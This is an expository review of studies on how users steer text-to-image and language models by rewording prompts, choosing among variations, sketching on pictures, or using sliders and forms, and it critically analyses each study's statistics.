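Users generally say they are good at revising. Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 234 students between July and September 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*. Of the five prompting skills in the questionnaire, refining a prompt after the first response got the most agreement, at 72.2%. Asked to imagine a research assignment, 74.3% said they would revise the prompt or add information if the response was unsatisfactory.

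An optional final question asked about difficulties. Only 12.8%, about thirty people, gave a substantive answer, and about twelve of them described trouble getting the model to produce what they meant. One wrote that they had described everything in great detail, but "it still does not understand what I mean". Another wrote that repeated requests for revision confused the model and made the output worse.

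Fan and Liu conclude that being willing to revise a prompt is different from being able to diagnose why the output missed the goal. Suppose the fox faces the viewer when the writer wanted it seen from behind. If the prompt left out the viewpoint, she should add it. If the model didn't follow the instruction, she should rephrase it. If the model can't draw foxes from behind, she should try another tool, and if the result was just bad luck, she should run the same prompt again. A user who responds to every bad picture by adding detail is willing to revise, but adding detail is the right remedy only when the prompt left something out.

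Fan and Liu's survey didn't test students' ability to diagnose a mismatch, because it collected opinions and not prompts or outputs. The answers are also hard to interpret. 63.7% of the students endorsed short, direct instructions over lengthy descriptions, and 69.2% endorsed specifying all details at the outset, so at least 32.9% endorsed both. Fan and Liu suggest that good prompts may depend on selecting and organizing the relevant information, which would reconcile the two views. Some students may also have agreed with whatever sounded sensible.

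*OnGoal* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It describes a chat interface that tracks the user's goals and points out where a response has misread or overlooked one. People using an ordinary chat interface often repeated similar prompts when the model drifted from what they wanted, and made little progress. Those with OnGoal changed their prompts to address the problems it flagged. The first group was evidently willing to revise, but had less help finding what had gone wrong. However, OnGoal's explanations often led users to reconsider their goals in light of the model's interpretation, so any closer match between goal and output could be partly due to a change in the goal.

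Even experienced users can struggle to say what they want. Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, studied eight people who used language models intensively at work and found that many couldn't say what they wanted until the session made them reflect on it.

Professional programmers have partly solved this problem by writing down their standing wishes once. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 people build an application with their own tools, so they could compare what developers say with what they do. The developers had moved much of their planning into instruction files that an AI coding system loads automatically. This saves them from explaining a project's conventions every time, but teams rarely check whether the files work, and a badly worded rule affects every request.

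### Learning the system's vocabulary

Users who keep revising start to write in the system's style. As their sessions went on, Pyae's participants wrote prompts that increasingly resembled AI-generated scripts, with terms for style, lighting and the arrangement of space. Pyae interprets this as users adapting to the system's language rather than the system to theirs.

Learning new terms can help users convey what they want. If the fox writer learns the film term "over-the-shoulder shot", she can ask for the view she already wanted in one phrase instead of describing it at length. A new term can also make users aware of a decision. Someone who learns the word "composition" from a help page may realize for the first time that she has preferences about it.

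Some evidence suggests that professional knowledge helps. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 professional artists got an image model to copy pictures more accurately than 49 laypeople did. The researchers had expected artists to have a better command of the relevant vocabulary. But artists are also trained to look closely at pictures, and these artists had more experience with AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

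*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate two reasons why beginning programmers fail to get working code from a model. The students might not know the technical terms, or they might not realize how much information the model needs. The information mattered more. If the same is true of pictures, the fox writer will gain more from remembering to mention the viewpoint than from knowing what filmmakers call it.

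Users may come to ask for whatever the system's vocabulary makes easy to ask for, a danger Hutchins and colleagues already saw in the software of the 1980s. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for signs of this in more than six million prompts from CivitAI, a platform where people share versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. Between October 2023 and April 2024, the prompts became more repetitive as popular tags and descriptions spread. Equal-sized monthly samples showed the same trend, so the growth of the collection doesn't fully explain it. Images from similarly worded prompts also tended to look similar.

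That doesn't show that the shared vocabulary narrowed anyone's wishes. People who want similar pictures will write similar prompts, and the range of topics stayed fairly stable over the seven months. More than half the users in April were new that month, so the trend may come partly from newcomers who copied popular prompts. To show narrowing, researchers would have to follow individual users and find out what they wanted before they learned the tags.

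Suppose the writer wanted her fox to look a little lonely. She tries "lonely" a few times and gets foxes in the rain, while "cozy, warm lighting" gives her an attractive picture nearly every time, so she switches to that. Her prompts now succeed more often, and she may sincerely say that she has become better at prompting. But she no longer asks for a lonely fox, and we can't tell from her prompt log whether she changed her mind or gave up.

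## Rewording the prompt toward a known target

The writer's prompt log can't show whether she stopped wanting a lonely fox or gave up on getting one. Target-reproduction experiments avoid this problem by setting the goal in advance. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (2025) calls the task "image regeneration."

The two largest recent experiments of this kind are both compatible with users steering the model modestly, although their results seem to disagree. Vafa and colleagues found that revision helped only a little, and that a program with no access to the goal achieved half as much as the users did. Jahani, Manning and colleagues found that users' rewording accounted for about half the benefit of switching to a better model. The first figure compares the program with users, while the second is a share of the benefit from a better model, so the two aren't directly comparable.

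### Five attempts at a picture

Vafa and colleagues presented their experiment at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and their March 2025 preprint gives the detailed figures. They tested ten image models: four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of OpenAI's DALL-E, two of Flux, and one each of Ideogram and Photon. The 277 paid participants tried to reproduce 554 goal pictures. They wrote five prompts for each goal and saw each result before writing the next.

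Separate judges then imagined trying to make the goal picture and getting the participant's picture instead. They said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the pictures, "very unsatisfied" with 27%, and "very satisfied" with only 10%. These figures cover all five attempts, so a user who keeps only her best picture would do better than they suggest.

The judges also compared each participant's first picture with her fifth and last, and found the fifth closer to the goal 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If scores are normally distributed, this means the fifth prompt's average score was about 0.43 standard deviations above the first's. Revision therefore helped, but the last picture was still worse than the first 38% of the time.

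The rate varied from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon, but the ranking of the models may be mostly noise because each had only about 55 goal pictures. With samples that small, ten models equally responsive to revision would produce rates with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation is about 7.

In a further survey, Vafa and colleagues let participants choose the seed as well as the words, so that someone who liked a picture's style could keep the seed that had produced it. This made no significant difference to how close they got to the goal picture. Participants did get closer when the experimenters restricted a model to the seed that had produced the goal picture, though this narrowed the range of pictures the model could make. Some of the distance between a user's picture and her goal therefore comes from the random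 seed, and a better description can't remove it.

### Losses after the prompt

To separate bad descriptions from the model's failures to follow good ones, Vafa and colleagues asked judges whether each prompt better described the goal picture or the picture it produced. The judges chose the goal picture for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts.

If a model followed its prompts perfectly, its pictures would fit them at least as well as the goal does, and the judges would choose the goal no more than about half the time. The 54% for first prompts is only slightly above that, but the 62% for fifth prompts is harder to dismiss. From first to fifth prompts, the figure rose for eight of the ten models, stayed the same for one and fell for one.

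The likely reason is that participants added correct details about the goal and the models didn't draw all of them. Suppose the goal shows a fox from behind, with a blue book and a brass lamp. A user who first writes "a fox reading" and later mentions all three details has described the goal much better. If the model gets only the lamp right, her picture has improved less than her prompt. The details missing from the picture are already in her prompt, so they are no longer part of the specification gap.

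### Progress without seeing the goal

For the blind control, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, only the first prompt from each of 100 of the five-prompt sequences. GPT-4o wrote variations, and the original image model turned them into pictures. DreamSim, an automatic similarity measure designed to agree with human judgments, then compared these pictures with the goal.

The users' best pictures scored 23% higher than their first ones on this measure. GPT-4o achieved 52% of that improvement with four variations and 87% with twenty.

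GPT-4o was instructed to write "more detailed" variations, which could have given it an unfair advantage. The target images came from a collection of unusually detailed captions, so adding almost any plausible detail might have brought the generated images closer to the targets.

But the figures don't suggest a large advantage of this kind. If the variations were no better on average than the first prompt, going from four to twenty should multiply the expected gain by about 1.63, and the actual factor was 1.67. If each variation had been one standard deviation better on average, the factor would have been only about 1.4. This check is rough, since it assumes normally distributed scores and rests on 100 sequences, but it suggests that GPT-4o mostly gained by having more chances.

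The remaining 48% of the users' improvement is unlikely to be all steering, because their fifth picture beat their first only 62% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4o's four variations gained 1.16 standard deviations by luck, so the users must have gained about 2.24. If they had done this simply by writing better prompts, their later prompts would have been about 1.2 standard deviations better than their first on average, and the fifth picture would have beaten the first 80% of the time.

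The users' prompts may have varied more than GPT-4o's, which would reconcile the figures. Someone who tries a photograph, then an oil painting, then a close-up will get a wider range of scores, and so probably a higher best score, than someone who keeps rephrasing the same description. A modest improvement in the average and about one and a half times as much scatter would roughly reproduce both results. Users may also have found a good prompt on the third or fourth attempt and then made it worse.

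Another possibility is that the human judges were less consistent than DreamSim, which would pull their verdicts toward 50%, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues also used DreamSim to judge text revisions in a later experiment that compared rewording with picking among suggested images. The last picture from rewording beat the first only 55% of the time, though with an older model.

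The 48% can also understate how much users steer. The users' gains and GPT-4o's are both measured from the user's first prompt, so the comparison leaves out everything that prompt conveyed. A participant who described the goal perfectly at the first attempt would have almost nothing left to gain, and would look the same as someone who couldn't steer at all.

### Rewriting headlines

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment with five language models. They had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style and tone, then showed participants both versions. Participants had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original headline into the rewritten one. Their prompts could use words from the original but not from the rewritten one, so they couldn't just dictate the answer.

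Sixty-two participants worked on 118 headlines. Judges were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. They found the last headline closer to the target than the first 47% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, so there is no sign that revision helped.

Participants could not use words from the goal, so this is weak evidence about ordinary writing. Someone who wants the word "fiasco" in a headline can normally ask for it. These participants had to describe it instead, and they may have run out of ways to do so after the first prompt.

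### Ten pictures for every prompt

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the pictures' scores. They analyzed 18,560 prompts that 1,893 participants wrote in December 2023.

Jahani and colleagues showed each participant one of fifteen target pictures, such as a piece of graphic design or a photograph of a building. Participants had 25 minutes and had to submit at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. They didn't tell participants which model they were using, but did tell them that it retained nothing from one prompt to the next.

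The score came from CLIP, a neural network that represents each picture as a long list of numbers, or vector. Similar pictures have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the pictures are. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

DALL-E 3 users could have done better because their model was better or because they wrote better prompts for it. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran the saved prompts again on both models. Let *Q*(*m*, *p*) be the average score when model *m* receives prompts from group *p*, where 2 and 3 stand for the two versions of DALL-E. Then

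*Q*(3, 3) − *Q*(2, 2) = [*Q*(3, 2) − *Q*(2, 2)] + [*Q*(3, 3) − *Q*(3, 2)].

The first bracket is the change in score when the DALL-E 2 users' prompts are run unchanged on the newer model. The score rose by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The second bracket is the difference between the two groups' prompts on the newer model. DALL-E 3 users' prompts scored 0.0079 higher, which accounts for the other 49%, allowing for rounding.

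Random assignment makes this good evidence of steering. The groups differed only by chance at the start and neither knew which model it had, so their prompts could differ systematically only because they had seen different pictures. The model had no memory, so the earlier pictures must have influenced the later ones through the users. Jason Allen's first 623 prompts could have influenced his 624th in the same way.

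DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over the session. They were also more likely to build on their previous prompt instead of starting again. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of both groups' prompts, so the longer prompts contained more description. A plausible explanation is that users asked for more details after seeing the model draw the ones they had requested.

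On DALL-E 2, a weaker model, the prompts written by DALL-E 3 users scored only 0.0020 higher than those written by DALL-E 2 users, a difference that could easily be chance. Details in a prompt therefore help a user steer the output only if the model can act on them.

The 49% is a share of a small gain and does not measure how much of a picture's quality comes from revision. The advantage from better prompts is about 0.09 standard deviations. This estimate is also uncertain, since the reported significance level (*p* = 0.024) implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. The data are thus compatible with users' rewording contributing much less than half of the gain, or considerably more.

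The replay also doesn't measure the total effect of revising. Both groups revised their prompts, so anything they learned equally well cancels out. If every participant learned after two attempts to mention the background, all the pictures would improve, but this would add nothing to the 49%.

The results by attempt help show when the adaptation happened. DALL-E 3 users were ahead from the first attempt through the tenth. Their lead on the first must come from the model or from chance, because no one had yet seen a generated picture. Jahani and colleagues attribute the better prompts to trial and error within the session, which fits the growing difference in prompt length. But their main estimates average over all the attempts, so they don't show how much a typical user's prompts improved between the first and the tenth.

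Jahani and colleagues compared participants at different performance levels and found no clear sign that skilled users gained more from adapting their prompts, although they had expected this. The better model itself helped the weaker performers most.

### A rewriter between the user and the model

In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, and the participants didn't know. OpenAI's developer interface did this by default at the time. For the ordinary DALL-E 3 group, the experimenters added a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged, which prevented most but not all of the rewriting.

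The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (confidence interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

This seems to conflict with the blind control, in which a similar language model also added detail without seeing the target and achieved half of the users' improvement. The difference is that Vafa and colleagues scored the best of several pictures, while Jahani and colleagues scored the average. Suppose the target shows a fox in a room with a bookshelf, and four blind rewrites each add one item, either a scarf, a cat, a fireplace or a bookshelf. The picture with the bookshelf gets closer to the target and the other three get further away, so the best picture improves even though the average gets worse.

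The 58% probably combines two harms. Rewriting can spoil the picture from a good prompt, and it can mislead users about what their words do. If a user deletes "cozy" and the next picture has a different armchair, she may conclude that "cozy" produced the first armchair, when GPT-4 had chosen both. Running these participants' original prompts without the rewriting would show how much of the loss came from their learning less.

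The result doesn't apply to every automatic rewriter, because GPT-4's rewrites weren't meant to help users copy a picture. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes other methods that rewrite prompts to make the picture match the text more consistently, or to suit a user's preferences based on past interactions. But even a rewriter that interprets a prompt perfectly can't supply a detail that only the user knows.

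### A game with a visible score

The earlier experiment *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) gave users much more feedback. Players of an online game tried to reproduce a target picture with Stable Diffusion and saw a similarity score from 0 to 100 after every prompt. The game recorded 51,026 attempts at 191 targets between March and May 2023. The count of 2,250 players may include some people more than once, since the game didn't track them from day to day.

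The seed stayed fixed, so players couldn't improve their score by rerunning the same prompt, but they could try different wordings and keep whichever scored best. The experimenters had tried fifty seeds for each target and chosen one that could produce an image close to it.

The average score rose from 51.9 for the first prompt to 70.3 for the last, which Vodrahalli and Zou treat as the player's best. But players made about nine attempts on average, and luck alone would put the best of nine independent attempts about 1.5 standard deviations above the first. If a player's scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points across wordings, luck would account for the whole gain.

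Editing a prompt raised its score 48.6% of the time and left it practically unchanged 10.2% of the time, so it must have lowered the score the other 41.2%. Among edits that made a difference, about 54% were improvements. This is better than chance, but some of the excess could come from players who stop as soon as they get a good score, since their last edit will usually be an improvement.

Players mostly made small changes to their first prompt, even when it scored badly. Different players reached high scores with different descriptions, and their wording did not become more alike as their pictures improved. Their best prompts also didn't tend to be closer to the target's caption than their first ones were. So a user doesn't have to find one correct phrase, but she may spend a long time adjusting a description she would do better to abandon.

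Vodrahalli and Zou also measured steerability as the expected number of attempts before a player scores above 80. By this measure, pictures of cities and nature were easier to reproduce than artistic and fantasy pictures. But a player who changes words at random will also score above 80 eventually, so the number of attempts reflects filtering as well as steering.

### What the comparisons measure

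The experiments differ in how they would look if users had learned nothing, and in what besides steering could explain the results.

| Comparison | Result | Expected without learning | Other possible influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues: fifth picture against first | Fifth closer 62% of the time | 50% | Users keep wordings that worked by accident |
| Vafa and colleagues: best blind rewrite against user's best | 52% of the user's gain | About 100% | Users' prompts vary more or less than the rewriter's |
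| Jahani and colleagues: two groups' prompts on DALL-E 3 | 0.0079 in favor of DALL-E 3 users | 0 | Users keep wordings that worked by accident |
| Vodrahalli and Zou: each picture against the previous one | 48.6% better, 41.2% worse | Equal shares | Players stop after a success |

The replay by Jahani and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that users steer the model, because averaging removes most of the luck in individual pictures and random assignment rules out most other differences between the groups. But it doesn't show whether users understood why their better prompts worked or only tried different wordings and kept the ones that gave better pictures.

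The distinction may matter less to the user than to the experimenter. If a wording really makes suitable pictures more likely, the user can reuse it no matter how she found it. But a user who understands why it worked is more likely to succeed with the next picture. None of these comparisons tested whether users could apply what they had learned to a new target.

### From a target to a wish

Copying a visible target is easier than describing a real wish, because the participant doesn't have to decide what she wants. Target-reproduction experiments therefore mainly test the instruction gap and probably overstate how much of a real wish the whole process conveys.

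In another way, copying tasks are stricter than real life. The fox writer doesn't care about the pattern on the lampshade, so she would accept thousands of different patterns, but in a copying task every pattern except the original counts against her. The finding that judges were dissatisfied with 60% of the pictures therefore doesn't mean that users are dissatisfied with 60% of what they make for themselves.

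The choice of target also affects the scores. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, Jahani and colleagues used pictures from stock photo sites, which DALL-E may have been unable to match under any prompt. Their scores therefore include both a producibility gap and a steerability gap, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between two sets of prompts on the same model.

Real users can also stop whenever they like. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* describes a usual process in which a user refines the prompt until she gets what she wants or gives up. The data from the main image experiment by Vafa and colleagues include five attempts for every goal, and Jahani and colleagues required at least ten. A participant who produced an excellent picture on her third attempt had to keep going, so her last picture may be one she would not have made on her own.

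The bonus may have encouraged participants to take risks. Jahani and colleagues paid each participant four dollars, plus another eight if their best picture was among the top 20%. Since only the best picture counted, participants could improve their chances of the bonus by trying something wild. But the experimenters mainly measured the average over all of a participant's prompts, which wild attempts could lower. Every group was offered the same bonus, so it needn't have favored one of them, but it may have made participants look less skilled than they were.

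The greatest uncertainty is how far the results apply to current systems. The experiments used image models from 2022 to 2024, not those of 2026, and none let users correct a picture through conversation. If newer models follow detailed descriptions more reliably, users may gain more from writing them, as DALL-E 3 users did. Newer models may also get more right on the first attempt, which would leave less for revision to improve.

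Conversational editing would also change the task, since users could try to keep the parts of a picture that already matched, and experimenters would have to stop participants from uploading the target. Cheng et al. (2026) found in *GenCtrl* that users' ability to control language and image models was fragile and depended heavily on the experimental setting. The 62% and the 49% are therefore best read as results about particular models and tasks, and a current system could produce quite different figures.

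## Choosing, sketching and adjusting instead of rewording

The fox writer can often tell which of two pictures is closer to what she imagined, even if she can't say why. A system can use that judgment by letting her pick a picture and then offering more like it. Vafa and colleagues tried this approach after their earlier experiments showed that people gained little from rewording prompts. Other systems let users draw on the picture, move a slider or fill in a form.

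### One prompt, then four choices

In a method called image steering, a participant looks at a goal picture and writes one prompt. The system generates a picture from it, then makes two variations and shows all three. The participant keeps the current picture or switches to a variation, and the system makes two new variations of whichever she chose. She does this four times and can't change the prompt in between.

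Since the prompt stays the same, the variations come from changing the random noise. Let *z* be the noise behind the current picture, which is a long list of random numbers. To make a variation, the system mixes in fresh noise *ε*:

*z′* = ((1 − *s*)*z* + *sε*) / √((1 − *s*)² + *s*²).

The scale *s* runs from 0.1 to 1 and sets the size of the change. The denominator keeps the noise at the strength the model was trained on. At *s* = 0.1, the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old, so the picture should change only a little. At *s* = 0.5, the correlation is 0.71. At *s* = 1, none of the old noise remains, so the variation is another picture from the same prompt.

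Big changes may be useful early on, when the picture is still far from the goal, and small ones later, when there is something worth preserving. Vafa and colleagues found good sizes for these changes with reinforcement learning, in which a program tried different sizes and increasingly chose those that earned the most reward. Training it on real people would have been expensive, so they simulated a user who always picked the picture that DreamSim rated closest to the goal. The reward was the improvement from the first picture to the last. The program trained on 60,000 simulated sessions. For each round, it tracked how well ten sizes had done and kept testing those with little data. The sizes it learned don't depend on the goal, so the system can use them with real people, whose goals are unknown.

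### The 500-person study

Vafa and colleagues then recruited 500 people to compare rewording, choosing among variations whose size had not been tuned, and choosing among variations whose size had been learned. All three methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model that let the researchers alter the noise directly. Each method allowed five attempts, including the first prompt. The goals were either everyday images generated from ordinary captions or abstract tile patterns, which are harder to describe.

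| Method | Everyday images: last picture closer than first | Everyday images: average gain | Tile patterns: last picture closer than first | Tile patterns: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing, untuned | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing, learned sizes | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

With the learned sizes, choosing produced more than twice the average gain in DreamSim similarity that rewording did, on both kinds of goal. For everyday images, the difference between rewording (54.7%) and choosing with the learned sizes (74.2%) is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller advantage of untuned choosing (62.0%) over rewording could easily be due to chance.

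The simulated users chose by DreamSim, and the study also scored the real users by DreamSim, so the learned sizes were tuned to the same measure later used to evaluate them. But the real participants chose by eye, so this is less of a problem than if a program had made their choices.

### Choices that add up

People who could only pick one of three pictures made more progress than people who reworded their prompts and could ask for anything they liked. This looks paradoxical, because a single choice among three carries very little information.

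But each choice builds on the last, because the picture a user picks supplies the noise for the next two variations. If her choices move the pictures toward her goal, she is steering without writing anything, whereas someone who keeps generating new pictures from the same prompt is only filtering.

Suppose the fox picture has four features that matter to the writer: the viewpoint, the chair, the lamp and the weather outside. Each comes in three versions, which makes 81 possible pictures. If each round shows her the current picture and the two others that differ from it only in one chosen feature, she can settle the viewpoint in the first round, the chair in the second, and so on. After four rounds she has the picture she wants, and she has looked at only nine. Nine pictures chosen at random from the 81 would have included hers only 11% of the time.

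With three options per round, *n* rounds can separate at most 3ⁿ targets, which is 243 for five rounds and 81 for the four rounds in the study. A model can draw far more pictures than that, so the method depends on the first prompt to get reasonably close. Real variations also change several features at once. The picture with the right lamp may have lost the right chair, and the user has to decide which matters more to her.

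Accumulation may not explain the whole advantage. Participants who chose could keep the best picture they had seen so far, but for participants who reworded, the comparison used the fifth picture even if the third was better. If the first picture and the eight variations had been nine independent draws, and the user always recognized the closest one, her last picture would have beaten the first in eight out of nine cases (89%) without any accumulation.

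In the earlier experiment with ten models, users' best pictures scored 23% higher than their first ones, which averaged about 0.64, so keeping the best picture probably raised the score by around 0.15. That is nearly three times the gain from learned choosing for everyday images. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models, but rewording would clearly have looked better in the 500-person study if it, too, had let users go back to an earlier picture.

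To isolate the effect of accumulation, Vafa and colleagues would have needed another group that chose among fresh pictures from the same prompt, which setting *s* = 1 in every round would produce. The closest comparison in their data is between untuned and learned sizes, because both groups saw the same number of pictures and could keep their favorites. The learned sizes did better throughout, but only the average gain on tile patterns differed by more than two standard errors.

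### Breeding pictures

The idea of picking a picture and getting variations of it is much older than image models. In *interactive evolution*, a program shows a set of designs, the user selects some, and the program breeds the next set from them. Most such systems follow Blind Watchmaker, a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins, according to *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018). Researchers have used the technique for images, music, games and industrial design.

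Interactive evolution has two long-standing problems. The first is that people get tired after a few generations, and finding a good design can take many more. The website Picbreeder eased this by letting users continue from pictures that others had bred. The second is that breeding toward a specific goal often fails, because choosing whatever looks most like the goal at each step doesn't necessarily lead there.

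Bontrager and colleagues tried to reduce both problems by using a neural network that could draw only one kind of thing, such as shoes or faces. Twenty numbers determined each picture. The user saw twenty pictures at a time and could select as many as she liked. The program made a new picture by taking each of the twenty numbers from one of two selected pictures, then adding random changes whose size the user set with a slider. She could therefore select a face that was wrong overall but had the right hair, hoping the hair would appear on a better face. The program also added two entirely new pictures to each new set.

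Sixteen volunteers tried to reproduce a shoe and a face, with at least ten generations for each. The shoes mostly came close, some within a few generations, while the faces usually matched in only a few characteristics. The system had generated the target shoes, whereas volunteers could pick any public-domain photograph of a face, or their own. The network may not have been able to draw those faces, so the poorer results could reflect a producibility gap as well as a steerability gap. People are also less particular about the difference between two similar shoes than between two similar faces. *CG-GAN* (2019), which applied the approach to the facial composites used in police work, described such evolved images as sometimes resembling their targets.

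A more recent system uses all of a user's choices instead of only the latest. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) consider someone who wants a picture of her childhood street and has got as close as she can with words. In each round she sees several pictures and marks the one or more that come closest. The system estimates from all her answers so far how satisfied she would be with pictures it hasn't yet shown, and uses the estimate to decide what to show next. It asks for choices instead of scores because people find it hard to say how far a picture falls short.

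Thirty outside volunteers compared the final images with the targets and favored this system over five alternatives. Those alternatives also relied on human feedback or on learned models of people's preferences, so the result is better evidence about how to use choices than about whether choosing beats writing. The system typically needs about fifty answers, with a wait after each. That is a lot of work for one picture, though it may be worthwhile for a picture of one's childhood street.

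### Drawing on the picture

Choosing limits users to what the system offers. If none of the foxes has its lamp on the left, the writer could instead draw an arrow from the lamp to where it should go.

Park, George and colleagues (2026) compared drawing with typing in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, a study of 17 professional designers and 13 design students. Each participant edited pictures to match a target under three conditions. In the text condition, they typed an instruction and used a mouse to mark the area to change. In the visual condition, they used a pen to add arrows, circles, rough sketches and short handwritten labels. In the third, they could use either method or both. Each set of edits included adding an object, changing an object's shape, adding a pattern, copying a feature from another object, and turning, resizing and moving things.

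Drawing was faster than typing for the last four of these edits. To turn an object, for example, participants needed 16.9 seconds on average with a pen and 30.3 seconds with text. Drawing and typing times did not differ significantly for adding objects, changing shapes or adding patterns. Timing started at the first stroke or keystroke, so the figures leave out thinking time before that.

Participants also rated drawing as less mentally demanding than typing, at 2.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale. They rated the combination highest for expressing what they wanted and for refining a picture step by step. But the questionnaire asked how clearly they could express an edit and what they *expected* the method to do for step-by-step refinement, not how the pictures turned out. Park and colleagues didn't measure how closely the edited pictures matched the targets, so although designers found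 drawing quicker and easier, the study can't show whether it got them closer to the target pictures.

The pen may account for some of the difference, since participants typed and used a mouse in the text condition but drew with a stylus in the other. The system also had an advantage that everyday software would lack, because it sorted every request into one of seven types of edit, the same seven that the study tested. An arrow can mean "move this", "turn this" or "copy this pattern over there", so it is easier to interpret when the list of possibilities is short.

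Drawing also relied on words, because a language model first turned the marks into a written description of the edit, and the image model worked from that. The arrow spared the designer from putting the edit into words, so it mainly helped with the instruction gap.

### Turning words into sliders

Matters of degree are especially hard to specify in words. One participant in a study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, wanted a text cut by about half, asked for something shorter, and got a version a fifth as long as the original. Their system lets users turn phrases in a prompt into controls. "Funny" can become a slider, "three paragraphs" a counter, "include a table" an on-off switch, and "for my manager" a menu of possible readers.

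The slider works by changing the odds of each next piece of text. At every step, the system calculates how likely the language model is to produce a given word with "funny" in the prompt and without it. Let *F* be the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. The system then uses

log *p*(with slider) = log *p*(without "funny") + *λF*,

where *λ* is the slider's setting, from 0 to 3, and the system rescales the results so that the probabilities still add up to one. At 0 the word "funny" has no effect, and at 1 it has its ordinary effect. If "funny" doubles the odds of some word relative to the alternatives, a setting of 2 makes them four times as high and a setting of 3 eight times. This is steering in a very direct sense.

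Zhang and colleagues compared this method with asking a model for a given intensity on a scale from 1 to 7. A slope of 1 would mean that each one-step increase in the setting raised the perceived intensity by one step. The average slope was 0.61 for the sliders and 0.32 for the written numbers. A language model rated the intensity, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

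Twelve daily users of language models then tried to reproduce target texts, an email in one condition and an explanation in the other. Each text had three versions for different readers or purposes, and each version had four requirements, such as a formal tone or a bulleted format. Participants met an average of 3.61 of the four requirements with the controls and 3.31 with ordinary chat (*p* = 0.036). Both conditions used the same model.

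The participants' ratings differed by much more. They rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the new system and 4.08 with chat. The two scales measure different things, so one can't be converted into the other, but a user who judged by her sense of control could easily expect a bigger improvement in the text than she got.

Even the measured improvement may not come from the sliders alone. The system also suggested preferences that users hadn't mentioned, highlighted the phrases a control had affected, and kept a map of earlier versions. Zhang and colleagues also defined the target texts by the same kinds of preference that the controls were built to handle. A target that was hard to break down into tone, length and format would have been a tougher test.

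### Filling in a form for an app screen

*Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* applies a similar idea to app design. Its researchers collected 907 pieces of prompting advice and example prompts from six services that generate interfaces, and sorted the information designers are supposed to provide into four levels: the product as a whole, its visual style, the purpose and content of each screen, and individual parts such as buttons. Their system presents these levels as a form. Users can fill in the fields themselves or type a description for the system to sort into them, and they can leave any field blank.

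After generating a screen, the system can fill in the form again based on the result. A designer who asked for "playful" can then see that the request produced bold type and a purple gradient. The system also warns about conflicts, such as asking for a screen that is both minimalist and dense with information. When the user changes one field, the system gives the model that specific change and the existing code to preserve.

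Fourteen designers, engineers and product managers used this form and an ordinary chat interface, both with the same generating model. Each made some screens to detailed requirements and others more freely, with at least three rounds of revision per task. On a seven-point scale, they rated the form 6.00 and chat 3.71 for ease of modification, and 5.64 and 3.86 for control. The gap was smaller for how well each system helped them match their goal, at 5.64 against 4.86.

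Five participants described chat edits that spread to other parts of the screen. One had asked for a change at the top, and the buttons at the bottom changed color. Nine praised the form for limiting edits to the intended part, though the system still regenerated the whole component each time and could alter things it shouldn't.

All of these outcomes are users' opinions. Outside judges could have checked the finished screens against the detailed requirements, but *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* leaves comparing the interfaces themselves to future work. It is therefore good evidence that people felt more in control with the form, but only indirect evidence that they got better screens.

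### Where words work better

When Park and colleagues let designers use text and drawing together, the designers' choice between them depended heavily on the edit. Participants mostly used arrows to move things. To add a new object, 27 of the 30 combined a drawing with text, typically drawing to show its position and writing what it was. To change a shape, they relied more on words, since "double-decker bus" is easier to write than to draw. One designer said she would write "golden retriever" because the AI knew what the dog looked like better than she could sketch it.

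A name like that brings in everything the model has learned about the thing. Words are also convenient for changes to the whole picture, such as a different style or a new sky, which would take a long time to draw. In Zhang and colleagues' study, eight of the twelve participants often preferred a plain prompt for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls wasn't worth the effort. Some also went back to typing when they wanted a quality that nobody had thought to make a control for.

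Some of the app designers noticed that long descriptions lost detail when the system divided them into form fields. Several also found that both the form and chat handled unusual, strongly branded styles poorly.

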